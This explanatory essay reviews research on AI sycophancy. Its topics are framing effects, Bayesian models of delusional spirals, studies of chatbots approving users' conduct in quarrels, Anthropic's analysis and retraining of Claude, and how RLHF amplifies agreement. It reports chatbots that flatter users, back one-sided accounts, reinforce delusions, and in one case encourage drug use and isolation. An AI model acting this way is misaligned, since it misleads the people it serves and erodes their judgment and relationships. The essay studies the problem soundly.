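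Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 also moved people's beliefs in the direction of the question, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The one on caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and an upset stomach. Adding a closing line about families who expect repayment to Sam's five stories might not be enough to correct the impression they gave.

In the four studies that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of people said they had searched in order to confirm what they believed, and the effects remained when those people were excluded. So a one-sided question is poor evidence of self-deception. Many people probably search for what they already have in mind, much as people in Wason's number task test the rule they have thought of. The answers about motives are not conclusive, though, because people might well not notice their wishes shaping a search.

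Searching more didn't correct the problem, since people who searched twice ended up with beliefs at least as closely tied to their starting beliefs as people who searched once. It helped more to ask people, before they searched, how their beliefs might have differed had they used the opposite term. This cut the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. People also changed their beliefs when a search engine or chatbot gave them broader results than they had asked for, and they rated these results as no less useful. They were apparently willing to use evidence from the other side once they had it. Leung and Urminsky warn that this may not hold for people with strong views they resist changing, and Sam may be one of them.

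The wording of a question can affect what an assistant concludes as well as what it finds. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked paired questions, such as whether a treatment works or whether it doesn't. The models had the same summaries each time, so their conclusions should have matched. When the researchers asked the same positively worded question twice, the two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time. When they asked opposite versions, agreement fell to 72.0%. The drop was larger in four-turn conversations where the user kept leaning one way, from 78.4% to 70.7%.

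A drop of four percentage points is small next to the 24% of pairs that disagreed when the question hadn't changed. Someone who wants a particular answer may gain more by asking again than by rewording. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of wording in nine openly available models tested on law, medicine and finance. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 55–62% with neutral wording, 70–90% when the question named the right answer, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. But these were fairly small models that had to answer in a few words without working through the problem, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found the same ordering for health questions, even when the models could rely on retrieved documents.

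Talking to a chatbot can also make people's questions more one-sided. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a policy question, such as whether to cancel student debt, using a conventional search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that favored the person's own view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged about 1 percentage point with the search engine and 15 or 16 with the chatbot. Chatbot users wrote longer, more opinionated questions, perhaps because the chatbot replied to them in conversation.

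In a second experiment, the difference rose to 43 points among people whose chatbot leaned toward their own view, compared with 16 for a neutral chatbot and 12 for one that leaned the other way. People noticed when the chatbot leaned against their view, but those whose chatbot agreed with them didn't rate it as significantly more biased than others rated the neutral one. The chatbot is now old, and participants asked only three or four questions each. Still, this is a small feedback loop, because agreeable answers led to more one-sided questions, which would tend to bring back more agreeable answers.

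### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Two papers from February 2026 model how selected evidence affects a person over a whole conversation. Both assume that the user reasons perfectly and has no preference about what to believe, so any harm must come from the evidence.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths imagine a user who has seen some evidence and thinks several hypotheses are possible. The user tells a chatbot one of them, and the more probable they find a hypothesis, the more likely they are to name it. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the world as it is, whichever hypothesis the user named. A sycophantic one draws its example from the world as it would be if that hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this, and updates by Bayes' rule as if the example came from the actual world.

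Suppose Sam is 70% sure that gifts are usual, and the other figures are the same as before. Sam has a 70% chance of telling the chatbot that gifts are usual, and then it produces a gift story 60% of the time. Otherwise Sam says they are unusual, and it produces one 30% of the time. Overall, Sam hears a gift story with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. A gift story should raise Sam's confidence to (0.7 × 0.6)/0.51, or 82%, and a repayment story should lower it to (0.7 × 0.4)/0.49, or 57%. The average is 0.51 × 82% + 0.49 × 57% = 70%, Sam's original confidence, and calculating it requires no information about what families actually do.

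Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. If *d*₀ is the user's original evidence and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example, the expected value of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) is *p*(*h* | *d*₀) for every hypothesis *h*. The chatbot is in effect sampling from the user's own beliefs, so the user can't learn about the world from its examples.

The average doesn't show that each person becomes more and more confident in one hypothesis as the examples accumulate. Out of 100 people who start where Sam does, about 70 would end up nearly certain that gifts are usual and about 30 nearly certain that they aren't. With fair examples, nearly all 100 would end up believing whichever hypothesis is true.

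The researchers tested this on 557 people with a version of Wason's task in which the hidden rule was "all three numbers are even". Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then supplied a new sequence, and people guessed and rated their confidence again, for three rounds in all. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

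| How the chatbot chose sequences | Example if the person guessed "increases by 2" | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | Any even numbers | 29.5% |
| To break the person's guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Its own choice, with instructions to praise the person | Varied | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions | Varied | 5.9% |

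The unmodified chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the unmodified chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 56.8 with random sequences. About 70% of people given random sequences still didn't find the rule, but they had learned that they didn't know it.

Random sequences also worked better than sequences chosen to contradict people, possibly because a contradiction can suggest a new mistake. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "goes up in equal steps", which is also wrong. So an assistant that simply took the sister's side might not give Sam a fair picture of family loans either.

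The comparison between random sequences and the unmodified chatbot is the most reliable. The difference between sequences that fit people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them could be due to chance. About 16% of people given random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if the discovery figures also left out 16% of the random group, and all of those people would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25%, roughly four times the rate with the unmodified chatbot.

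Nobody in this experiment had a reason to prefer one rule to another, so it shows people being misled rather than deceiving themselves. A preference could make matters worse by influencing which hypothesis Sam mentions and by making Sam less inclined to ask where the examples came from.

### How a rational user can spiral

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut off his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether someone could end up with such false confidence without any fault in their reasoning. Their model concerns a single claim that is either true or false. Each round of conversation has four steps:

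1. The user voices an opinion about the claim. A user who is 70% sure that it is true says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the claim. Each is somewhat more likely to point toward the truth (60%) than away from it (40%).
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it answers sycophantically, giving whatever report will most increase the user's belief in the opinion they just voiced, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
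4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule and voices a new opinion.

The bot backs up whatever the user said last rather than arguing for any particular view, and π measures how often it does so. At first, the user assumes that every report is honest and picked at random.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Users began at 50% and talked for up to 100 rounds. The researchers counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever a user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Each report changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5 under these settings, so reaching 99% takes twelve more reports for the wrong answer than for the right one.

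With an impartial bot, almost no users became sure of the wrong answer. The rate was significantly higher when one answer in ten was sycophantic, and it kept rising, reaching half when the bot was always sycophantic. The other half became sure of the right answer with as little justification. In both groups, the bot had reinforced whichever opinion users happened to form early on.

To check that false reports alone weren't responsible, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals too, but fewer at every level of π above zero.

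In the simulations, the risk of a spiral depends on how sycophantic the bot is, and even in the worst case only half of the users spiral. The risk is also lower for users who start out more confident of the truth. Some summaries of this work overstate the danger. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed", whatever the user's initial skepticism.

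### Would true statements or a warning prevent it?

One remedy is to stop the bot from making things up, so in the next set of simulations a sycophantic answer had to be one of the two facts the bot had drawn. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with π, and even when π was 0.1 they were significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

Suppose the user has just stated the false answer. An impartial bot will report a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot will report a true fact that supports it unless both facts point the other way, so it does this 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. A user who keeps stating the false answer to the sycophantic bot will hear more true evidence for it than against it.

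The bot also had only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could truthfully support the false answer more than 99% of the time. An assistant that can search the web for stories about family loans has far more than ten, so the simulations may understate how much a strictly truthful assistant could mislead a trusting user.

The other remedy is to warn the user. The researchers simulated a user who knows how the sycophantic bot works but not how often it is sycophantic (π), and who estimates both π and the truth of the claim during the conversation. Warned users spiraled much less often than unwarned ones at every level of π. Their rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell when π was 0.6 or more, because users notice when a bot nearly always supports whatever they have just said, and they stop trusting it.

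Combining the two remedies didn't remove the risk either. When π was 0.2 or higher, warned users who talked to a truthful sycophantic bot still spiraled significantly more often than those who talked to an impartial one. The truthful sycophant was more dangerous for warned users than the one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

However, the remaining risk for the warned user must be small. A user who reasons perfectly and understands the bot correctly will be right at least 99% of the time when they are 99% sure. So if they start at 50%, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. For a trusting user and a bot that is always sycophantic, the chance is about 1 in 2. Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that even a tiny risk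 affects many people when a product has a billion users. The larger worry is that a real person who reads a warning won't do anything like the calculation that makes it so effective in the model.

The simulations also don't show how sycophantic real assistants are. The paper takes a rough figure of 50% to 70% from an earlier study by Fanous and colleagues, which tested whether models gave in to users on mathematical and medical questions. Giving in is different from choosing facts to suit an opinion, and the rate varies between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites SpiralBench, a test using simulated 20-turn conversations, in which GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and a newer assistant may be more or less sycophantic than either.

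### Do real users know what they are talking to?

Real people fall somewhere between the trusting user and the warned one. Torres and Allan Brooks, who had become convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic, but neither stopped. Studies that Chandra and colleagues cite found that some people who detect sycophancy become more skeptical, while others accept it or even like it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

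Suspicion can also change how people ask. *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a study that the researcher Evelyn Jonas described at a conference in June 2026. About 50 people in Germany who were skeptical of nuclear power watched a video in favor of it, which left many of them angry or alarmed. The participants then looked into the subject with ChatGPT and any other tools they liked.

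More than half of the prompts were neutral, and only a small share asked for arguments on one side, although confirmation bias might have led many participants to ask for arguments against nuclear power. Participants explained that they expected ChatGPT to agree with them and wanted to avoid that, so they asked better questions instead of discounting the answers. Neutral wording helps, but it can't remove every source of selection, since an assistant may also draw on stored notes about what a user has said before.

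They were less careful about checking. About half asked ChatGPT for its sources but barely skimmed them, and only a few compared its answers with other sources. By the end they felt less angry and more confirmed in their views. Yet they saw somewhat more benefit in nuclear power after the video, and still did after using ChatGPT and six weeks later. So for at least some of them, ChatGPT seems to have relieved the discomfort of being challenged without undoing what they had learned. The study was small, and people may ask more balanced questions when they know researchers are watching. They may also find it easier to be fair about nuclear power than about a personal matter such as their own debts.

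Checking elsewhere matters because the simulated users had no other source of information. Suppose a truthful bot chooses between two facts and answers sycophantically 60% of the time. A user who keeps stating the false answer will hear support for it about 54% of the time. One randomly chosen outside fact for every two answers would be enough to make the evidence favor the truth again on balance. If the bot can choose from ten facts, the user would need about three outside facts for every answer. Few people check that much, and Jonas's participants hardly checked at all.

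*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's love of flattery and the quality of outside sources to this kind of model. The user's opinion can then settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional, and past a certain threshold sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's initial leaning. This is closer to self-deception than a model in which the user has no wishes, but it is still only mathematical, and nobody has measured how much flattery it takes to cross such a threshold.

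Chat logs from people who developed delusions offer some evidence of this feedback loop. In the logs analyzed in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fit the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. A feedback loop would produce this result, but the logs can't show how the same people would have fared with a different chatbot. Most users also never have conversations like these.

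Outside evidence may also do less good if people bring it back to the same conversation. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's belief when the user raised it. If Sam pasted in a survey showing that most families expect repayment, the chatbot might give reasons why this family is different. Sam would do better to reread the messages from the week the sister lent the money, because no assistant chose what went into them.

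## Asking for a flattering reading of one's own conduct

To answer request (c), whether the sister is overreacting, an assistant has to judge how two people behaved from a description that one of them wrote, and rereading old messages won't settle the question.

### Why taking the user's side looks reasonable

Suppose Sam writes, "I borrowed money from my sister a while ago. I'm going to pay it back, but things are tight, and now she's furious and says she can't trust me." From this account, the sister seems to be overreacting, and a sensible stranger might agree. But if she told the same assistant what the money was for and how Sam spent half of it, the assistant could just as reasonably tell her that she has every right to be angry.

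If one of the two people in each quarrel is mostly at fault, and both ask an assistant that always sides with the user, the assistant will be wrong half the time. But someone who read only one conversation might find nothing wrong with the answer, and the assistant usually cannot hear the other side.

Researchers can get around this problem by giving a model both sides of a conflict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a benchmark called ELEPHANT, which draws on Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. A model shows "moral sycophancy" if it clears both parties when each tells their own version of the same conflict. The paper treats this as inconsistent, which is fair if the two versions agree on the facts. But if each version omits facts the other includes, a model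 can clear both people without contradicting itself.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity. For each dispute, some about loans and inheritance, the model always reads a paragraph from each party, both based on the same facts. The researchers change only the order of the paragraphs and which party is the user. If the model's verdict changes to favor whichever party is the user, the model must be responding to who is asking.

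Expert knowledge doesn't solve the problem. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations, found that they can base their analysis on a client's unverified story and then use sound legal knowledge to support it. The researchers could detect this because they had the court's record of each case, whereas Sam's quarrel has no such record. Without one, the advice could have looked successful, since it addressed the client's concerns and sounded helpful.

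### How often models approved of what people did

The best-known measurements come from the 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who tested eleven models from March to August 2025. Their preprint lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven models with downloadable weights from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. These models are now old, so the rates below may not apply to the assistants people use today.

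The paper's headline figure, "49% more often" than humans, is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers that took a clear stand approved of the asker's conduct 39% of the time. The models' answers did so 87% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 77% to 94%. The gap is 48 points, so the models were more than twice as likely to approve. The figure of 49 appears to be an average of this gap and those from two other sets of prompts, 51 and 47.

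However, most answers didn't take a clear stand, and the researchers excluded these because human raters couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Readers can add them back using counts in the preprint.

| Answers to advice questions | Clearly approved | Clearly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of eleven models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models still approved about twice as often as people did, but the gap shrank to 13 points, and two of the smaller models approved about as often as people. Rates of disapproval differed more, with people openly criticizing the asker in about one answer in five and the models in about one in thirty. An assistant like this might not praise Sam for the holiday, but it would be unlikely to object to it.

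The second set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, each with a top-voted comment that found the writer at fault. When the models had to reply with only a verdict, they cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. When they could answer freely, they cleared the writer in 56% of the answers that took a clear stand. Tossing a coin would have cleared 50%, so these results alone don't show whether the models were lenient or had poor judgment. Leniency is more likely, because the models were also reluctant to criticize people on the advice questions.

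The Reddit users had heard only one side too. But people usually tell stories in their own favor, so if readers blame the writer anyway, the other party's version would probably not have changed their minds. Cheng and colleagues also report that the result held when they used paid online workers' judgments as the standard.

The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct. In one, the writer considered claiming that they had sent some documents earlier and that the mail had returned them. The models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a clear stand, with rates from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. There were no human answers for comparison. Each statement was a single sentence from a longer post, so the models saw only part of one person's side of the story.

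These rates may not match what people see in a consumer app. Cheng and colleagues reached at least some of the models through developers' interfaces, and companies commonly tune their apps for warmth and rapport. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found a difference between the two. Conlon and Schwardmann compared many models on the 30 decision tasks in their experiment and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that newer models are better at judging quarrels.

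### What approval does to the person who asked

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being one of four people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had cleared. One was a man who told his parents at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, while they were at the home of his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks before. Participants read a reply that either approved of the person's conduct or criticized it. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

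In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a party, and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a seven-point scale, after approval than after criticism.

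| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The ratings for making amends combined three questions about whether people should apologize, do something to improve the situation, and change something about themselves. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Three-quarters of them apologized or admitted fault in the message after criticism, compared with half after approval.

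Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these effects. People trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. Approval had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. In the live chat, people who received approval rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, reported 8% to 9% more trust in the AI, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, perhaps because people enjoy hearing that they were right.

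In the live chat, fewer than 10% of the approving chatbot's replies mentioned how the other person might see things, while the critical chatbot's replies did so much more often. Although an assistant can't ask Sam's sister for her side of the story, it can ask Sam what she would say. Cheng and colleagues suggest that leaving out the other person's perspective may be one reason approval makes people less willing to make amends.

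### How much of the effect came from flattery?

All three experiments compared an AI that approved of the person's conduct with one that took the other person's side. Judging from the live-chat figures, people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after approval and about 4.2 after criticism. If they would have said 5.2 without talking to any AI, the approval had no effect and the criticism caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

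Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For the neutral AI, they had a model write a reply and then removed any remaining validation in a second step. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral AI did.

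These results don't directly contradict Cheng's. Ibrahim and colleagues measured blame and perspective-taking, and a person can feel more justified without blaming anyone else. Their neutral AI may also have seemed mildly approving. Still, the comparison suggests that Cheng's figures overstate the effect of approval alone, since part of the difference probably came from criticism making people more willing to apologize.

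It is also unclear how many people in the live chat were wrong to feel they were in the right. The researchers deliberately asked about fairly minor conflicts in which either person might have a case. They instructed each chatbot to approve or disapprove before it received any details of the conflict, so the approving one must sometimes have been correct and the critical one sometimes unfair. The experiment shows that a verdict chosen without regard to the facts can change how people see their own conduct. The evidence that such a verdict can move them away from the better answer comes from the imagined conflicts, where other readers had already judged the person to be at fault.

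The experiments measured people's intentions right after they read or chatted. Sam might leave a conversation feeling wronged but apologize the next morning when the sister calls.

### Feeling better than average

Approval might also affect what people think of themselves in general. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Participants had a short conversation with a chatbot. Depending on the experiment and the group, the chatbot affirmed their views on a political issue, such as gun control, challenged those views, discussed the issue without special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs.

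Talking to the sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, although the conversations were about politics. Many people already think highly of themselves. *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence* (Heck, Simons and Chabris, 2018) reports a survey of 2,821 people in two samples. Some of the 65% are right, and more educated people were more likely to say they were above average. But if "average" means the median, at least 15% of Americans must be mistaken.

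People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. Sam would therefore have no obvious reason to discount the approval.

The chatbots in these conditions were told to be agreeable, so ordinary ones may have weaker effects. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o made people's political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, while GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect. The last experiment tested validation and one-sided facts separately. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the facts mainly drove the change in attitudes and the validation mainly drove enjoyment. It would be useful to know which of them raised people's opinion of themselves, since request (c) asks mostly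 for validation.

The effect on self-ratings may not last. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of three AI systems or to a group that used none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI didn't rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than people with the neutral one did. They did rate themselves slightly higher relative to specific people in their lives, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). A difference of this second kind would matter more for Sam, who is quarreling with a sister.

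Several differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Rathje's participants had only brief conversations about politics, while Ibrahim's used the AI repeatedly to discuss their own lives. A short-lived boost after one flattering conversation would fit both results.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find that people with the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over the three weeks, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. The drop in satisfaction seemed to depend on how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did. The drop was small, though, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. Three weeks is also a short time in a relationship between siblings.

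### Sycophancy in real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) studied people who brought their own problems to an assistant they had chosen, rather than one assigned to them in an experiment. It examined a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. An automated classifier identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 27% of these concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

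Another classifier assessed whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality, and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships are a much more common subject than spirituality, and the figures imply that about a third of all the sycophantic conversations were about relationships.

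Two patterns in the relationship conversations resemble request (c). In the first, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic gives the example of telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. In the second, Claude helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

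The 9% isn't comparable with the rates from the *Science* paper, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of the user's conduct in 79% of the advice answers that took a clear stand. That study counted all clear approval, including deserved approval. Anthropic designed its classifier to count only excessive behavior, and its rate covers all guidance conversations, including those where Claude gave no verdict. The difference between the two figures is therefore weak evidence of whether Claude improved.

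### When users push back

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and gets only one side of the story.

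The difference between 18% and 9% may overstate the effect of pressure. One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that test if nobody challenges it. Anthropic's examples of pushback also include users who supply a flood of one-sided detail. Claude might be right to change its answer when it learns something new, even from someone with a stake in the answer, but not when a user merely objects.

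Pushback also can't explain most of the gap between relationships and other subjects. If it raises the rate from 9% to 18% everywhere, then its presence in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% of others, adds only about half a percentage point. Pushback may have a stronger effect in conversations about relationships. The one-sided account may also contribute, because a question about a relationship nearly always concerns someone who isn't there to give their side.

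### Training Claude to resist, and testing the result

Anthropic used these patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships, which it then used in training two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's public document on how Claude should behave.

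To test two new models, Anthropic used conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave each new model part of a conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. The test is demanding because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved on personal guidance in general, although the new training data covered only relationships.

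In one test conversation, a user asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It had no more access to the recipient than the older model, but it made better use of what the user had told it.

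Anthropic cautions that many things change between one model and the next, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The choice of test conversations may also have exaggerated the improvement. If the test included conversations where Opus 4.6 had failed, the comparison was somewhat unfair to it, because some of a model's failures are bad luck and it would probably do better on a second attempt. Versions of Claude also graded responses in both training and testing, so the new models may partly have learned what a Claude grader rates highly.

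The halved rate applies only to these deliberately difficult conversations, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 flatters people in ordinary use. Anthropic also notes that Claude's users aren't representative of the population and that its automated graders can misclassify conversations, though staff checked a small number of them by hand.

Transcripts also can't show what people did next, or whether they were right about the other person. If Claude agreed that Sam's sister was overreacting, a classifier could detect that Claude had reached a verdict after hearing only one side, but not whether the verdict was correct or whether Sam later showed her the conversation as proof.

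## Why assistants go along, and what users want on reflection

Anthropic had to train Claude on specially written conversations to make it hold its position about relationships. Assistants need this kind of correction partly because ordinary training can turn a slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong habit of agreeing.

### How a slight preference grows

Developers commonly convert people's choices between answers into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

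P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose two answers to Sam are equally well written, but one agrees that the sister is overreacting and the other doesn't. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the gap between their scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Developers then adjust the assistant so that it earns more reward. With no other constraint it could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The weight of this penalty is β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that the optimum is a reweighted version of the starting model:

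new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β)

If β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. An assistant that initially agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time. If β were 1, it would agree 55% of the time, which is how often the raters preferred agreement. The raters' preference therefore determines the direction of the shift, and the weak penalty amplifies it. With β at 0.1, an assistant that initially agreed 10% of the time would rise to 45%, and one that agreed 1% of the time would rise to only about 7%.

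Agreement can grow even if raters give corrections higher scores on average, because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to the highest-scoring answers. If every correction scores 0.2, while a quarter of the agreeing answers are charming enough to score 0.5 and the rest score 0, the agreeing answers average only 0.125. But with β at 0.1, an assistant that initially agreed 50% of the time would end up agreeing 84% of the time, and nearly all of its agreeing answers would be the charming ones.

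These figures describe where training would end if it reached the optimum and nothing else in the reward favored accuracy. Real training usually stops earlier.

### What raters prefer

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much raters favor agreement in three large collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, paid workers imagined they had made the request themselves and picked the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. An automated grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column below excludes ties.

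| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The assumed 55% is therefore about right for the general tilt toward agreeable answers. But putting these percentages straight into the formula would be a mistake, because an answer that challenges the user gently counts as more agreeable than one that does so bluntly, and many of the agreeable answers went to people who were right.

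The results are more revealing when broken down by type of claim. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when users made valid factual claims, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 14 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one, a harmless preference. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. For contested moral or interpersonal claims, which are closest to Sam's question about the sister, the margins were 20, 15 and 3, in the same order.

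Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded misplaced validation the most, possibly because they were judging answers to their own questions. But the collections differ in other ways, including the kinds of questions people asked. Raters in general favored validation more strongly when the user had shown little openness to disagreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because raters generally like agreement. That seems right about the raters, but even a weak preference for agreement can be enough to teach a model to flatter. They also note that a model trained on many cases where agreement was deserved may still learn that agreement in general earns reward. They didn't train a model on these choices, so the size of that effect is unknown.

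The researchers trained one model on an AI's judgments. Developers often replace human raters with a second model that grades answers against written criteria. The researchers had Claude write criteria for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

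After 1,000 training steps, versions of a small Llama model trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained toward the opposite values. The gap appeared for all 20 values and was largest, at 6 points, for supportiveness. At step 10 it had been only 0.3 points. The researchers had picked values that were likely to favor sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Training on well-meant criteria can therefore increase flattery, but the increase in this experiment was small. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, without any training.

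### The GPT-4o update

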